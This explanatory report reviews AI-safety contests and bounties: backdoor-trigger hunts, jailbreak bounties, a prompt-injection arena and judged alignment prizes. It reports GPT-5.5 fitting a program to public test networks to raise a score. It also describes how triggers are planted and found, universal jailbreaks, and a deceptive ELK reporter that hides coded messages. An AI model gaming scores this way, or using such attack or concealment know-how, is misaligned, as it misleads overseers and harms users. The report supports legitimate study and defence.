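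The AI systems sometimes improved a program's score without making it work better on new networks. During the warm-up, violeta was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to improve a program in a loop when the score suddenly got much better. violeta asked a second model to check the work, and it found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the program to the public test networks. violeta then banned this and had other agents check for it. The private test would have exposed the problem anyway, but only after violeta had wasted time on a program that didn't work on new networks.

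AI also made it easy to build things that didn't help. Pepper's program included a learned component, meant to be central to its design, that accounted for 61 percent of the computing. Tests after the contest round showed that removing it hardly changed the predictions. Without it, the program would have scored 1.3 times better.

Entries may also become more alike if everyone asks the same few models for ideas. At least four teams built the same set of 66,048 inputs in Phase 1. One participant, andrei_bulzan, suggested that language models might be part of the reason, though the teams were also reading each other's posts and the set is close to the best possible of its kind. If bulzan is right, an organiser benefits less from having many AI-assisted entrants than they might expect.

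### Who published their methods

The Alignment Research Center wanted ideas it could use, and a score doesn't show how a program achieved it, so the Center set aside a fifth of the main prize money for the best idea, which it would judge itself. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say it was most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, performance tricks and AI-written code that nobody could decipher. Entrants had to say how much they had used AI and label any explanations they hadn't checked. Winners of the score prizes had to release their code under an open-source licence.

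The licence condition did nothing to make people share their methods during the contest, or to make losing teams share them afterwards. In the first version of the census, jamesrahenry concluded that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". One participant had looked through 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. Some published write-ups also left parts out. The public leader at the end of Phase 1, ednacob, had not explained how they reached an error about one-fifth of the lowest that fixed sets of inputs could achieve.

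This evidence doesn't show whether the prizes or something else kept entrants from publishing their methods. Writing up a method takes time, and many of the 864 entries may have been small variations on one another. But 504aldo published their code and 25 failed ideas about five weeks before Phase 2 closed, saying they didn't expect to catch the leaders. That is consistent with the prizes discouraging entrants who still hoped to win from publishing.

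Other people soon used the code. One participant counted 13 exact copies on the leaderboard. Another changed a single setting and improved the score by about 3.5 percent, which moved them up 14 places. A third wrote that the list of failures had helped them when they were stuck.

### The results, and what they could show about trained networks

The organisers planned to announce the winners on 15 November 2026. By early December, neither AIcrowd nor the Center seems to have published final results for either phase, or an account of what the Center learned. AIcrowd had promised a report comparing the methods after the contest. The public leaderboard scores are provisional until the results on new networks come out.

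A winning entry would estimate the average output of a certain kind of random network more accurately than the other entries, using the same amount of computing. If it did so without sampling, it would support the Center's belief that analysing weights can replace running the network, at least for networks of that shape.

An excellent score wouldn't show that the method can find rare behaviour. The leading Phase 2 entry in September had a mean squared error of about 17 billionths, so its estimates were typically off by about 0.00013. If one input in a million raised a neuron's output by 1, the average would rise by 0.000001, over a hundred times less than the typical error. The method could therefore miss the event completely and still score this well.

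A program that runs a network on 66,048 inputs will almost certainly miss an event that occurs once in a billion, even if someone chose the inputs cleverly. In the Center's own tests, its analysis did better on rare events. With about as much computing as N samples would need, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 / N to within 30 percent. But the contest didn't score accuracy on rare events, so entrants had no reason to preserve it.

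The Alignment Research Center's methods start by assuming that the numbers inside a network roughly follow bell curves, then correct for the simplest departures from them. The Center expects training to make some much more complicated departures important, and thinks the algorithm would need extra "advice" about which ones to track. Some of the contest's gains may also not carry over to trained networks. 504aldo used a table of 16 constants fitted to eight public networks, which worked because every test network came from the same random process. Two trained models can differ in ways that no such table would capture.

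Even with a perfect method for trained networks, someone would have to specify what to estimate. The contest's target was a neuron's average output. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, the Center would first need a program that recognises catastrophic outputs, and a model more capable than that program might be able to fool it.

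## Bounties for finding flaws in AI systems

The networks in the White-Box Estimation Challenge were random, so they contained nothing dangerous to find. Other organisers pay people to search working AI models for bad behaviour. Some plant a flaw first, so they already know what there is to find. AI companies mostly pay for flaws they don't know about, and then have to decide whether a report describes a real flaw, how serious it is and what to do about it.

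### Jane Street's hidden triggers

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street offered $50,000 to people who could find hidden triggers in three large language models. Each was an altered copy of DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, and behaved normally until it received a particular kind of input. Entrants could download the models, or use them over the internet and see some of their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Jane Street also supplied a much smaller warm-up model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by one of two friends who entered together, puts the computing time needed to plant the triggers at about 20,000 hours on graphics chips.

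*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up. The warm-up model wrote out the golden ratio in words when given the first 15 digits of pi. Three people fully solved one of the three large models. When given a grid of dots and letter Os, that model computed the grid's next step in the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Nobody fully identified the triggers in the other two, and Jane Street kept the triggers secret when it announced the winners in May.

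The two friends got their most useful clues by comparing an altered model with the original. They exaggerated the change that training had made to each weight of the warm-up model. If training had moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, for example, multiplying the change by five would set it to 0.60. With enough exaggeration, the model began writing out the golden ratio without any trigger. They then ran an automatic search for inputs that made the normal warm-up model produce the same output, and several of those it found contained the word "pi".

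This worked less well on the large models. The friends found a candidate behaviour for each one, and sensible checks made them more confident that someone had planted it. For example, they couldn't find reliable triggers for the same outputs in the original DeepSeek model. But they were wrong about the model that played the Game of Life, for which their candidate was endless repetition of "ODE".

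Kruger claimed to have solved all three after six weeks and more than 5,000 logged tests, but all three answers were wrong. Kruger had noticed that the models refused an odd request until they received a supposed trigger, but later concluded that they had only been playing along with a suggested role. Kruger had also tried one of the winning approaches, which was to look for the pieces of text that the altered weights responded to most strongly. The search turned up a lot of dots and Os, but Kruger discarded them as noise and pursued readable words such as "October".

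Some of the false leads were real quirks of the models. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes how one model repeatedly wrote insecure password-checking code after certain harmless opening lines, including "Hello". A company about to release that model would want to know this, but in the contest it counted as a wrong answer. Jane Street didn't fully control what it had planted either, since the warm-up trigger often fired at any mention of pi.

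### MIT's planted image triggers

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a smaller contest of this kind from September 2023 to March 2024. They took a network that recognises objects in photographs and retrained it to make particular mistakes. For instance, a smiley-face sticker made it label almost any picture a bullfrog.

The contest tested interpretability tools, which are meant to help people understand what a network has learned. For each of the twelve public triggers, entrants used their tool to produce ten pictures or captions, and 100 contractors used these to try to pick the right trigger from eight options. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the prize was $4,000 for the best entry that beat the existing record of 49 percent correct, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. A team led by Jieun Yun set a new record.

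Another four triggers were kept secret as a test set, with a $1,000 prize for each. Five entries included guesses. All five identified a spoon as the trigger that made the network classify an image as a lawn mower, and two identified all four triggers.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) concluded that tools could now help people find stickers and ordinary objects that act as triggers, but not styles, such as giving the whole picture the texture of jaguar fur. Yet the style triggers fooled the network at least 82 percent of the time, compared with at most 43 percent for ordinary objects. The tools may have failed to pick up the styles, or they may have produced pictures that people couldn't interpret. The results don't show which happened, because the contest measured the tool and the person together.

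### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Casper and colleagues call finding planted triggers a basic sanity check, and note that many real flaws probably don't work like them. A tool that can't find a planted trigger is unlikely to find subtler flaws, but a tool that finds one may only be detecting traces of the planting.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives good reason to worry about this. The researchers examined 33 models given extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on unrelated text and compared the activations for the first few words. The difference alone often revealed the subject. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying the details, than an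 agent that could only chat with the models.

Mixing ordinary text into the extra training removed most of the traces, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. An organiser who wants a realistic test should probably do this and accept that fewer people will solve it. The test still wouldn't reproduce what is hardest about natural flaws. They can develop gradually during broad training, so there may be no clean original to compare the model with.

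How much a tool can find also depends on how the organiser planted the trigger. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and a method that examined only the weights ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 possible pieces of text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that produced phrases about deployment for a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. None of the phrases set off the hidden behaviour, but an investigator could use them to decide where to look. A contest that pays only for the exact trigger would not reward such a lead.

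*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, which describes a July 2026 contest, reports that every published scanner that could run on the contest's language model missed the planted trigger, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one.

### What a company bounty has to specify

An organiser can define what counts as a flaw without knowing which flaws a model has. OpenAI's biology bounty covers jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI has a fixed list of biology questions that its models should refuse to answer. To win, a tester needs a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets answers to all of them without triggering the company's monitoring. Requiring answers to every question separates a serious failure from a lucky one, since someone trying to make a weapon would need many answers.

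OpenAI first ran the bounty in July 2025 as the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), and has repeated it for newer models. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person with one prompt that worked on all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to succeed on all ten using several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and covered the model only in a desktop coding application. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic has run similar programmes since 2024, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak at first and up to $25,000 in 2025.

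A bounty that pays only the first person to succeed is worth much less to a tester than its headline figure. Suppose a tester expects 200 hours of work to give them a 10 percent chance of being first. A $25,000 reward then pays an average of $12.50 an hour, and a $50,000 reward pays $25. OpenAI may also give smaller awards for partial successes, but it decides when and how much, so a tester can't count on them.

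The first-finder rule is meant to stop a company from paying for the same flaw twice. In ordinary software, two reports are duplicates if the same repair fixes both. Duplicates are harder to identify with a language model, because prompts that look nothing alike may exploit the same weakness, and similar prompts may need different repairs.

OpenAI's public safety bounty covers a wider range of problems, so it needs rules about severity. It includes attacks in which planted text hijacks an AI agent, a system that takes actions for its user, but OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* requires these attacks to work reliably. Getting a model to be rude, or to give information that anyone could find with a search engine, doesn't count, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. SecurityWeek reports that the maximum reward is $7,500, for a serious problem that OpenAI can reproduce, submitted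 with a clear suggestion for fixing it.

Requiring flaws to be reliably reproducible makes reports easier to check, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single screenshot proves little. But the requirement can exclude important flaws. An attack that works one time in 20 has a 92 percent chance of working at least once in 50 attempts, and some attackers can try thousands of times.

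Repairs to AI models are also harder to check than the software repairs in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA reran the inputs that had triggered the flaws. A company can rerun a jailbreak in the same way, but the model may refuse that prompt and still comply with similar ones. To find out whether the weakness is gone, the company has to try many variations, and perhaps pay the original tester to attack the repaired model.

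### Red-teaming arenas

Red teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs an online arena where people compete to red team AI models. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the company relaunched the arena in October 2026 with its largest contest yet. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until early November.

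The contest was about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will come across during a task, such as a web page. Gray Swan builds simulated environments for the attacks so they can't do real damage. A simulation can also make results easy to check. For example, if the aim is to make an agent send a private file to a stranger, the organiser can look at the record of what the agent sent.

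An arena also shows sponsors roughly how hard each model is to attack. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, entrants got past the safeguards of some open Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though skilled entrants could still usually get past their safeguards within about a day. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that companies have since made their models much more robust.

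As models improve, fewer people are able and willing to attack them. The best performer in the original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots, but attacking agents takes more technical skill. About 15,000 people had joined the arena's online community, and Fredrikson said the number would be falling if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep them interested. The company now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites its best entrants to do other testing work, which gives people a reason to take part even if they are unlikely to win a prize.

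### What an unclaimed bounty proves

A successful claim proves that a flaw exists. If nobody claims a bounty, the organiser learns only that the people who knew about it either didn't think it was worth trying or tried and failed. In Jane Street's contest, for example, two of the three large models were still unsolved at the end, even though both certainly had hidden triggers.

An unclaimed bounty is stronger evidence that a system is secure if more people made a serious attempt to claim it. Suppose a safeguard may have a flaw that each serious tester has a 5 percent chance of finding. If the flaw exists and 30 people seriously look for it independently, there is a 21 percent chance that they all miss it. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance of such a flaw should therefore lower that estimate to about 18 percent if nobody finds one. If only five of the 30 tried seriously,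 the estimate should fall only to about 44 percent. A company that wants outsiders to believe its safeguards are strong should therefore publish how many people took part, how long they worked and how skilled they were.

An unclaimed $50,000 bounty doesn't show that a successful attack would cost an attacker $50,000. Suppose an attempt takes $10,000 worth of time and has a 10 percent chance of working. A tester would earn only $5,000 per attempt on average, so it wouldn't make sense to try. But the same attempt would make sense to a government or criminal group that valued success at more than $100,000.

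When testers find no flaw in one version of a system, the next version may still have one, as happened at Anthropic. In 2024 the company invited outside testers to attack a prototype of a new safeguard, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 it opened a version to the public. Within a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Anthropic had changed the public version to refuse fewer harmless requests, so the earlier testers may not have missed anything.

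Organisers can make the absence of a claim more informative by raising the reward steadily until someone claims it. The organiser of the July 2026 contest doubled its reward daily, so that it rose from $800 to $51,200 over the last six days. Anyone who had the answer early could wait for more money, but someone else might claim the reward first. The date of a claim would therefore show roughly how much money it took to get the problem solved.

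Another way to estimate how many flaws remain is to plant some and see what share of them the testers find. Finalists in a DARPA competition found 86 percent of the planted software flaws and 18 that nobody had planted. If the unplanted flaws were just as easy to find, there were about 21 of them, and three remained. But planted flaws can be much easier to find, so the number remaining was probably higher.

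### Secrecy and legal protection

Testers must apply to join OpenAI's biology bounty, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the 2025 edition, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Gray Swan also has testers sign such agreements in its private arenas, where AI companies sometimes provide models without their usual safeguards.

There is a strong case for keeping the details of a working biology jailbreak secret. Publishing them would help people misuse the model before the company could fix it, and perhaps misuse other models afterwards if the same method worked on them. The model's answers could also be dangerous to publish. Software companies commonly ask researchers to wait before publishing a flaw, but a patch usually fixes software more completely than a company can fix a language model.

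A blanket agreement also hides information that wouldn't help an attacker. Testers can't say how many attempts failed or whether the company rejected a good report, and they can't warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The public has to rely on what the company chooses to publish. Secrecy also makes the work less attractive to academics, who build their careers on publications.

A company could keep the prompts and answers secret but still publish the number of testers, the hours they spent, the number of successful claims and the time it took to respond to each. An independent body with access to the secret reports could check these figures. Publishing them would somewhat embarrass the company, but it seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

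Researchers who test a model's safeguards outside a bounty programme often break the company's terms of use. They could lose their accounts or face legal action for work that the company ought to welcome. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI companies should protect outside researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. It also calls for standard report forms, disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected, since one flaw may appear in several companies' models.

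The main objection to legal protection is that a malicious user could claim to be doing research. The rules can partly address this by requiring researchers to promptly report what they find, avoid other people's private data and keep dangerous details to themselves. A company could still ban anyone who broke the rules. For work as sensitive as biology, it may be reasonable to vet people before they start, as OpenAI does. But a bounty limited to people the company has chosen and flaws it has thought of can't replace legal protection for everyone else.

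### When reports become cheap

A bounty depends on reports being hard to produce and easy to check. Language models can reverse this, because anyone can use one to write a long, convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist.

The best-known case is curl, a free program for transferring data that is maintained by a small group and runs on a very large number of devices. Starting in 2019, the project paid more than $100,000 in bounties for 87 confirmed security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that more than 15 percent of reports used to be genuine, but that the share fell below 5 percent in 2025. If each report takes two hours to check, the time spent per real flaw rose from about 13 hours to at least 40. The project ended its bounty in January 2026, mainly to remove the financial incentive to send in poor reports.

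It went on accepting reports without paying for them. By April, Stenberg was saying that worthless reports had become much less common, but that the project was receiving more reports than before, many of them good, and that dealing with them took hours every day. Ending the payments may have deterred people who were guessing, but AI tools also became much better at finding flaws in those months, so it isn't clear how much the decision achieved. Either way, the maintainers still had a lot of work, since a real flaw takes longer to deal with than a fake one. A funder who wants to make such software safer might do more good by paying for repairs than for more reports.

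Kruger's entry shows how much checking a planted answer saves. Kruger worked with Anthropic's Claude throughout and had several AI models debate the evidence, but the resulting report, though detailed and confident, was wrong. Jane Street could reject it by looking at the answers. A company that received a similar report about an unknown flaw would have had to rerun the tests and work out that the model was only playing a role.

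Organisers could reduce the burden by requiring a refundable deposit, which would discourage careless reports. If a made-up report has a 1 percent chance of earning $500, sending it is worth $5 on average, so losing a $10 deposit would make it unprofitable. But a deposit would also put off honest beginners, particularly those with little money. Vetting testers instead, as OpenAI does for its biology bounty, has a similar drawback and adds the work of reading applications.

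Where possible, an organiser should accept only demonstrations that a computer can rerun, such as an input that crashes a program or makes an agent leak a planted password. The organiser can then reject bad AI-written reports with little effort and still accept useful ones, whether a person or an AI wrote them. This doesn't work as well for the biology bounty, because someone still has to judge whether an answer would help a person make a weapon.

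## Judged prizes for open alignment questions

Prizes for ideas about how to keep future AI systems honest depend on expert judges, because nobody can test such an idea the way a company can rerun a jailbreak to find out whether it works.

### The AI Alignment Prize

The first AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds, from November 2017 to the end of 2018. Entrants published technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment, often as blog posts, and the organisers gave many entrants feedback. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, reported over 40 entries in the first round and tripled the planned prize money of $5,000.

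| Round | Entries | Awards | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | about $375 |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The total was $60,000. NunoSempere's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* puts it at $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000 and match the organisers' announcements.

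Entries fell while the average payout per entry rose more than fivefold. In the raffle model, the better odds should have drawn people back. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) thought the third round might have been too short, so they allowed more than five months for the fourth, but the extra time didn't help.

NunoSempere lists two limits that came up when the prize ended: it carried little prestige and took a lot of the organisers' time. Slepnev also thought many early entrants had come because the prize was new. Several people who had considered entering said they had lost interest because the winners were mostly established researchers who would have done the work anyway. This complaint had some basis, since three people, Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner, won or shared 8 of the 17 awards.

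A forum member who went through the awards noticed that none of the winners seemed to have a full-time job outside alignment. They seemed either to work on it already or to have financial support that let them do so. Turner replied as a partial exception, a student who had been researching molecule design and had spent five to ten hours a week on a method for limiting an AI's side effects.

The prize may still have made a difference to winners who already had time for the work. Garrabrant's winning entry in the first round, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, sorts the ways a measure stops being a good guide once someone tries to maximise it. It had sat in a drafts folder for months, 20 percent written. Garrabrant said that it would probably not have been finished without the prize, and that writing it led to all the posts that followed. Another researcher then helped turn it into a formal paper. Kosoy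 said that the prize had also prompted, or at least sped up, the research plan that won the third round.

The top award in the second round went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper that was already under way, so the work is harder to credit to the prize. In the comments under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement, a reader asked why the prize should reward work that would have happened anyway. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that if judges paid only for extra work, every winner would have to make it look as though the prize had caused theirs. He added that the money wasn't wasted if it went to people doing good research. That is a fair defence of giving them money, but a grant would also fund them, without asking the other entrants to work for nothing.

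### Eliciting latent knowledge

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, offered prizes for ideas on a much narrower problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Suppose an AI system predicts what a security camera will show in a room containing a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the room as it was, the system may have worked out what happened, but a person watching the video sees a safe diamond. The goal is to train a "reporter" that answers questions using what the system knows. But people can only train it on cases where they know the right answer. In those cases, a reporter that tells the truth gives the same answers as one that says whatever a person watching the video would believe, so training doesn't favor the honest one. Their answers differ only when something has fooled the people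 watching.

The Alignment Research Center's judges tested each proposal for training the reporter by looking for a conceivable situation, however unlikely, in which the training would still produce a dishonest reporter. According to the Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample already published, so that the judges had to think of a new one. A new idea that seemed promising enough could earn $50,000.

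One suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers vary with what is actually happening. An honest reporter gives different answers for a safe diamond and for one whose theft is hidden by a screen, while a reporter that repeats what people would believe gives the same answer for both. But a dishonest reporter could earn the reward by varying its answers at random. The Center had already listed this counterexample, so the best entries of this kind received only an honourable mention, worth $1,000.

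A better version rewarded the reporter if a second AI found its answers useful for some task. Random answers wouldn't help much, but the reporter could pass on information in code through its choice of words. The judges thought this was so easy that entries that failed this way also got only a mention. Some entrants blocked this code by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. To defeat those entries, the judges had to assume that the reporter hid its code in details nobody could check, such as what was happening on the dark side of the Moon. They considered this assumption substantially more pessimistic, so they gave those entries prizes.

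Sam Marks won with a different proposal, to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world has barely changed. If a thief raises the screen a little faster each time, at some speed the camera no longer records the movement. At that point the honest reporter still answers "stolen", but the dishonest one switches to "safe". The judges replied that the AI system might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the system's internal state but describes a very different world.

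The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, and the Center had a counterexample to every main type of proposal.

The counterexample rule made judging less arbitrary than it would be in a contest for good ideas about alignment, but the judges still had to decide whether a counterexample was really new. The Alignment Research Center admitted that it made many fuzzy decisions, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and made "plenty of mistakes" that it didn't have time to correct.

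The Center had also underestimated how similar the entries would be. Most explored approaches it had already considered. Of the 29 winning entries it listed by type, 16 were versions of rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI. The 197 proposals were therefore worth much less than 197 independent attempts. The Center may have partly caused this similarity, since everyone started from the same long report and list of failed ideas.

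The contest's ideas don't seem to have led directly to the Alignment Research Center's later research. In 2022, after the contest, the Center published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, about estimating a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. The Center called this problem central to its approach to ELK. The White-Box Estimation Challenge grew out of this work, and none of the contest's main types of winning proposal looks like an obvious source of it. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe the Center as still working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail.

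### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize, also held in 2022, was partly a scored contest. Language models usually get better at a task as they get larger. The organisers wanted tasks that larger models do worse at, because these might show that training teaches models something their developers don't want.

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) explain how they judged the entries. Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions with answers, and a graph of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them. The organisers then tried the questions on Anthropic and DeepMind models that entrants couldn't use, in case an entrant had picked questions that happened to confuse only GPT-3. Contractors also answered a sample of questions from each winning task and agreed with at least 98 percent of the entrants' answers. Without this check, an entrant could have made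 larger models look worse by marking right answers as wrong.

A computer could measure whether scores fell as models got larger, but not whether the result was important. Volunteer reviewers therefore rated each entry from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as how harmful the failure could be and how surprising it was, and the organisers made the final decisions.

The $250,000 pool consisted of a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. The organisers received 99 submissions and awarded eleven third prizes, one more than planned, but no grand or second prizes. Many of the tasks showed the right trend, but the organisers didn't think any of them demonstrated serious enough consequences in the real world. They could hold back the remaining $195,000 because they had published a standard for the larger prizes.

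In one winning task, the model had to finish the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Small models sometimes did, but larger ones, which had memorized the saying better, tended to write "fonder". In another task, the model had to give the first digit of π after π was redefined as 462.

The checks missed at least one flaw. A winning task, Modus Tollens, tested whether models could tell if a conclusion followed from two statements. A reader commenting on *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* pointed out that the right answer always seemed to be "yes". A model could therefore get full marks by always answering "yes", and a falling score might only mean that larger models answered "no" more often. The contractors wouldn't have noticed, because every individual answer was correct.

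Tests on larger models soon changed the main finding. In November 2022, the month after the contest closed, Google researchers began publishing results for PaLM, a model trained with about five times as much computing as any in the contest. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* that performance still fell steadily with model size on only four of the eleven tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and improved on one. Adding one solved example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on the other four.

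They suggest this happens because each task contains an easier one that medium-sized models do instead. Asked to round 93,786.33378597 to two significant figures, a small model guesses. A medium-sized model can round to two decimal places, so it confidently picks 93,786.33. A large enough model interprets the question correctly and picks 94,000.

A recovery didn't always mean that models had mastered the task. Wei and colleagues note that PaLM's largest version often did no better than its smallest. McKenzie and colleagues add that the larger versions still did worse than the small ones on three of the "recovered" tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 later did well on several tasks but still badly on the one about quotations.

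The contest therefore didn't produce a lasting list of things that larger models can't do, but it gave researchers shared data showing that trends in small models don't reliably continue in large ones. They could retest the claims within weeks because each entry was a set of questions and answers rather than an argument. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) used ten of the winning tasks to study how eight open models changed during training.

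Other researchers have kept looking for the same effect. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger open models did worse than smaller ones on 115 of 1,485 ordinary test questions. Models with up to 10 billion parameters got 66 percent of those 115 right, compared with 42 percent for larger ones. Some of that gap is bound to appear because the researchers picked out the questions on which larger models did worse.

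### Essays and benchmarks

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds a lot of AI safety work, launched the AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023 to find arguments that might change its views on how soon very powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 essays and gave six of them a total of $225,000. One argued that, judging by financial markets, investors don't expect such AI within 30 years. Another estimated a less than 1 percent chance that an AI would by default learn to fake good behaviour during training.

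The judges didn't agree with everything in the winning essays, and said they could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing different ones. This is less of a problem than it would be in most contests, because the sponsor, Open Philanthropy, wanted to know what would change its own mind. But when it announced the winners, it gave no example of a grant or forecast that any winning essay had changed. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a separate tournament, which had finished before the contest began, and called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its views.

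The AI Alignment Awards, which opened in 2022, offered prizes for work on how to build an AI that doesn't resist being switched off, and on how to stop an AI from learning a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach. The philosopher Elliott Thornley was one of the winners and has continued to write about the first problem.

SafeBench was a competition for benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran it with money from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the competition received nearly 100 submissions and paid $250,000 to eight winners, including three first prizes of $50,000. Judges considered how clearly a benchmark measured safety, how much good it would do if models improved on it, and how easy it was to run.

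A prize for benchmarks can turn an open question into a problem that a later contest could score. Experts only have to judge the benchmark once, and a computer can then score every model that takes it. One of the first prizes went to Cybench, which measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its developers had released it in 2024, months before it won, so the prize can't fully explain why it exists.

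### Money, judging and lasting work

| Prize | Entries | Awards | Paid | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | about 100 | 17 | $60,000 | $3,500 |
| ELK prize | 197 | 32, plus 24 mentions | $274,000 | $7,800, not counting mentions |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | 11 | $55,000 | $5,000 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | $37,500 |
| SafeBench | nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 | $31,250 |

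None of the organisers seems to have published how many hours the judging took. If two judges had each spent two hours on every ELK proposal, the judging would have taken 788 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour that is $78,800, more than a quarter of the prize money. The real cost is probably higher, because few people could judge these entries and most of them would otherwise have been doing alignment research.

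Terwiesch and Xu's formula for trial-and-error problems gives a rough idea of how many entries are worth reading. If each costs $400 to judge and the prizes total $250,000, the best number is about √(250,000 / 400) = 25. The Center read nearly eight times as many. It saved some work by grouping similar proposals, since one counterexample could answer a whole group, and by publishing new counterexamples during the contest so that later entrants had to address them. Another reason it welcomed everyone was to teach people how to think about the problem.

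Judged prizes also take up entrants' time. One participant spent 20 to 30 hours on ELK proposals that would have won $15,000 had the rules allowed it. If 25 hours was typical, the 197 proposals took about 4,900 hours and the Center paid an average of $56 an hour. That is decent pay for work that most people did in their spare time, though only 56 of the proposals won any money.

Larger prizes did not reliably produce more lasting work. The Inverse Scaling Prize cost the least and produced data that other researchers soon reused. *Goodhart Taxonomy* won $5,000. The Worldviews essays had the largest average award and a less visible legacy, but the comparison may be unfair to them. Open Philanthropy had recommended grants of $6.3 million to the Forecasting Research Institute alone, so an essay that improved one such decision could have been worth more than the whole contest cost, even if the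 public never saw its effect.

When the AI Alignment Prize ended, Slepnev doubted that more money would have saved it, and thought offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. The ELK prize is some evidence against this. It paid more than four times as much in total as the AI Alignment Prize, and the Alignment Research Center was surprised by the number and quality of the entries. But its question was also clearer, and it promised $5,000 to everyone who met the standard, so a good entry didn't reduce anyone else's chance of winning unless it used their idea first.

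### Finding people

Organisers often defend judged prizes as a way to find talented people and draw attention to a field, even if the entries aren't very useful. The Alignment Research Center said that a major purpose of the ELK prize was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. It paid for some ideas that it had already thought of, so it wasn't only looking for new ones.

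The participant who spent 20 to 30 hours on ELK didn't come up with anything they were excited about, but the time was worthwhile in that they came to understand the Center's report well enough to criticise its details. The contest also reached people who would never have read a technical report. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* used jokes to help explain the problem to the blog's large general readership.

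The first AI Alignment Prize had a similar effect on at least one reader, who said it had prompted them to put real effort into alignment. They said the money wasn't the reason, and guessed it was because the prize had shown them that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs. Turner, the student who won $2,500 in the third round, shared the top award in the fourth.

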